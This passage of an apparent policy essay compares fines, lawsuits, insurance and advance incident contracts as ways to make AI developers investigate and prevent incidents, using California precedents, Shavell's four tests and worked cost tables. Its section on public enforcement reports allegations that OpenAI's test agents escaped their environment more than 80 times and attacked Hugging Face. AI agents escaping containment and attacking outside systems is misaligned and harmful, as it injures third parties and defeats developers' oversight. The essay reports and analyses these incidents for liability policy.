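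But the low share gave workers' lawyers a reason to settle cheaply if the employer paid their fees. Landes and Posner had described the same temptation in class actions as a form of bribery. The evidence supports their view. State officials reviewed 1,546 settlements from 2016 to 2018 and gave 75% of them a failing grade or a bare pass. In 2016 a federal judge rejected a $100 million settlement between Uber and its drivers, partly because it set aside only $1 million for penalties that might have exceeded $1 billion.

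Business groups collected signatures for a vote on repealing the act, then withdrew the proposal in return for a reform in 2024. Workers now receive 35% of the penalties and can generally sue only over violations they suffered themselves. An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a complaint or a request for records pays at most 15% of the normal penalty. One that takes those steps within 60 days of the complaint pays at most 30%. The steps include auditing payroll regularly and acting on the results. It is too early to know how much the reform has improved the quality of the cases.

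California's experience with its Unfair Competition Law was worse. Anyone could once sue under it, even without being harmed. In the early 2000s a small law firm used it to threaten thousands of repair shops and restaurants over mostly minor violations, and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Many owners had good reason to pay because fighting the case would have cost more. In 2004 voters restricted private lawsuits under the law to people who had lost money or property, but the Attorney General kept the power to sue for the public.

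### What public authorities have done

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta used that power against OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment.

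California says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important. But OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

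California wants a court order that would make OpenAI test its models safely. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices. It is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing that METR and Redwood used in their investigation.

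The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after counting a very large number of separate communications. A developer can't easily weigh the cost of a precaution against a penalty that might be $400,000 or hundreds of millions of dollars.

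The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the allegation is true, METR and Redwood got more evidence by agreement within four weeks than the state got through subpoenas. But they had accepted a narrow set of questions, while a court can order a company to hand over evidence it would rather withhold.

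A group of attorneys general wants answers from OpenAI about the July incident, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026). At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported in September 2026 that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can seek a fine if the company then breaks that order. Its power to deter a first incident is therefore limited.

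### Shavell's four tests

In 1984 Steven Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between liability after harm and safety rules set in advance: who knows most about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. The tests are also useful for comparing an incident contract with fines and lawsuits, even though an incident contract isn't a safety rule.

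Liability works well when a company knows more about the risk than the government does, as AI developers do, because the company can choose the best precautions itself. A contract doesn't need to specify precautions either, but it does need to specify the evidence and skills an investigation will require, which is hard for a kind of incident nobody has seen.

A company that can't pay for the harm it might cause takes too little care. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in harm. Spending $50 million would halve that chance and save society $100 million on average. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so the precaution would save it only $10 million on average. It won't spend the $50 million, and a bigger fine wouldn't change that. An incident contract doesn't help much either, although its $2 million escrow deposit guarantees an investigation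 if the developer goes bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would do more for the victims.

A company may also escape a lawsuit because nobody notices the harm or can trace it to the company. According to NPR, California's complaint included more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. Higher damages can make up for the cases that are missed, as higher fines do. An investigator can't examine an incident that nobody has noticed, but logs that the developer can't alter make it more likely that someone will notice.

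Liability has the advantage on administrative costs, because nobody pays for a trial in a year without harm. The standby auditor in the earlier example costs an average of $1 million a year, with or without an incident. At a 5% chance of an incident each year, that averages $20 million per incident. A lawsuit over a major AI incident could also cost tens of millions of dollars, and could take years longer than the auditor would to establish what happened.

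Shavell concluded that society should generally use liability and safety rules together, because neither passes all four tests. The same seems true of liability and incident contracts.

### One incident under four arrangements

Suppose an incident does $100 million of harm to outsiders, and a regulator suspends the developer's model at a cost of $3 million a day. As before, the current auditor can clear the restart in 10 days, and a standby auditor can do it in 15. The last column shows the most the developer would pay each year for a precaution that cut the yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 2%.

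| Arrangement | Who pays | Auditor's gain from the incident | Developer's yearly incentive to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance terms | Developer $75 million, victims $100 million | $45 million | $2.25 million |
| Advance contract | Developer $45 million, victims $100 million | None | $1.35 million |
| Insurer-run response | Developer $55 million, insurer $90 million | None | $1.65 million, or $4.35 million if premiums reflect the precaution |
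| Enforcement only | Developer $125 million, victims $50 million, on average | $45 million | $3.75 million |

Nobody sues in the first two rows. The insurer has arranged a standby at an agreed price, the developer pays the first $10 million of the victims' damages, and the insurer pays the rest. Under enforcement only, the victims have a 50% chance of winning full damages. There is also no incident contract, so the current auditor can still demand an extra $45 million. The table leaves out ordinary fees, legal costs and the standby's retainer.

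The contract removes the auditor's windfall from working quickly instead of carefully, but it gives the developer the weakest reason to prevent an incident. Lawsuits give the developer a much stronger reason, but the auditor keeps its windfall of $2.15 million a year unless someone can make the auditor pay for the harm.

Together, the contract and lawsuits would cost the developer an average of $95 million per incident, with no windfall for the auditor. The total cost of an incident is $145 million, including $100 million of harm and $45 million from the suspension. If the court doubled the damages to make up for the victims' 50% chance of winning, the developer would bear the full $145 million on average. The precaution would then be worth $4.35 million a year to the developer, the same as with an insurer that adjusts its premiums accurately.

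Lawsuits also make an incident contract more necessary. Suppose the auditor holds a document that would raise the victims' chance of winning $100 million from 50% to 100%. Hiding it would save the developer $50 million on average. If the two split that saving equally, the auditor would get $25 million for its silence. Doubling the damages would double this payment. If a neutral archive already held a copy, the developer would have little reason to pay the auditor to hide the document.

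A legislature could reduce fines for developers that signed such a contract and kept to it, instead of making the contracts compulsory. Making them compulsory is more reliable, because the developers that expect the most damaging evidence would be the least interested in a reduced fine.

### When an audit should reduce liability

A completed audit could earn a developer a similar reduction. If it ended liability altogether, the developer would have no financial reason to deal with a danger the auditor had missed, even if its own staff knew about it. Shavell made the same argument about companies that comply with safety rules. The reduction should therefore apply to fines and not to the victims' compensation. California's 2024 labour reform similarly lowers an employer's penalties but not the wages it owes.

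Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of a $100 million fine, and a good audit reduces the fine to $15 million. The reduction is worth $1.7 million a year, which would cover most of the $2 million audit fee in the earlier example. It gives the developer much less reason to look for a lenient auditor than that example's $20 million liability shield.

Even the smaller reduction could encourage a quick audit if any certificate would do. It should depend on four conditions:

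1. Someone other than the developer chose the auditor, or a back-check confirmed its work.
2. The audit covered the system and the type of risk involved in the incident. An evaluation of biological risks shouldn't lower the fine for a cyberattack.
3. The developer gave the auditor the access it asked for and disclosed the problems it knew about.
4. The developer fixed the defects in the report by an agreed date.

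The last condition matters because a developer that ignored a warning has less excuse than one that never knew. But a court that severely punished every unfixed defect would encourage developers to choose auditors who find few. A fair rule would allow reasonable time for repairs and reserve the harshest penalties for developers that released the system anyway or hid the report.
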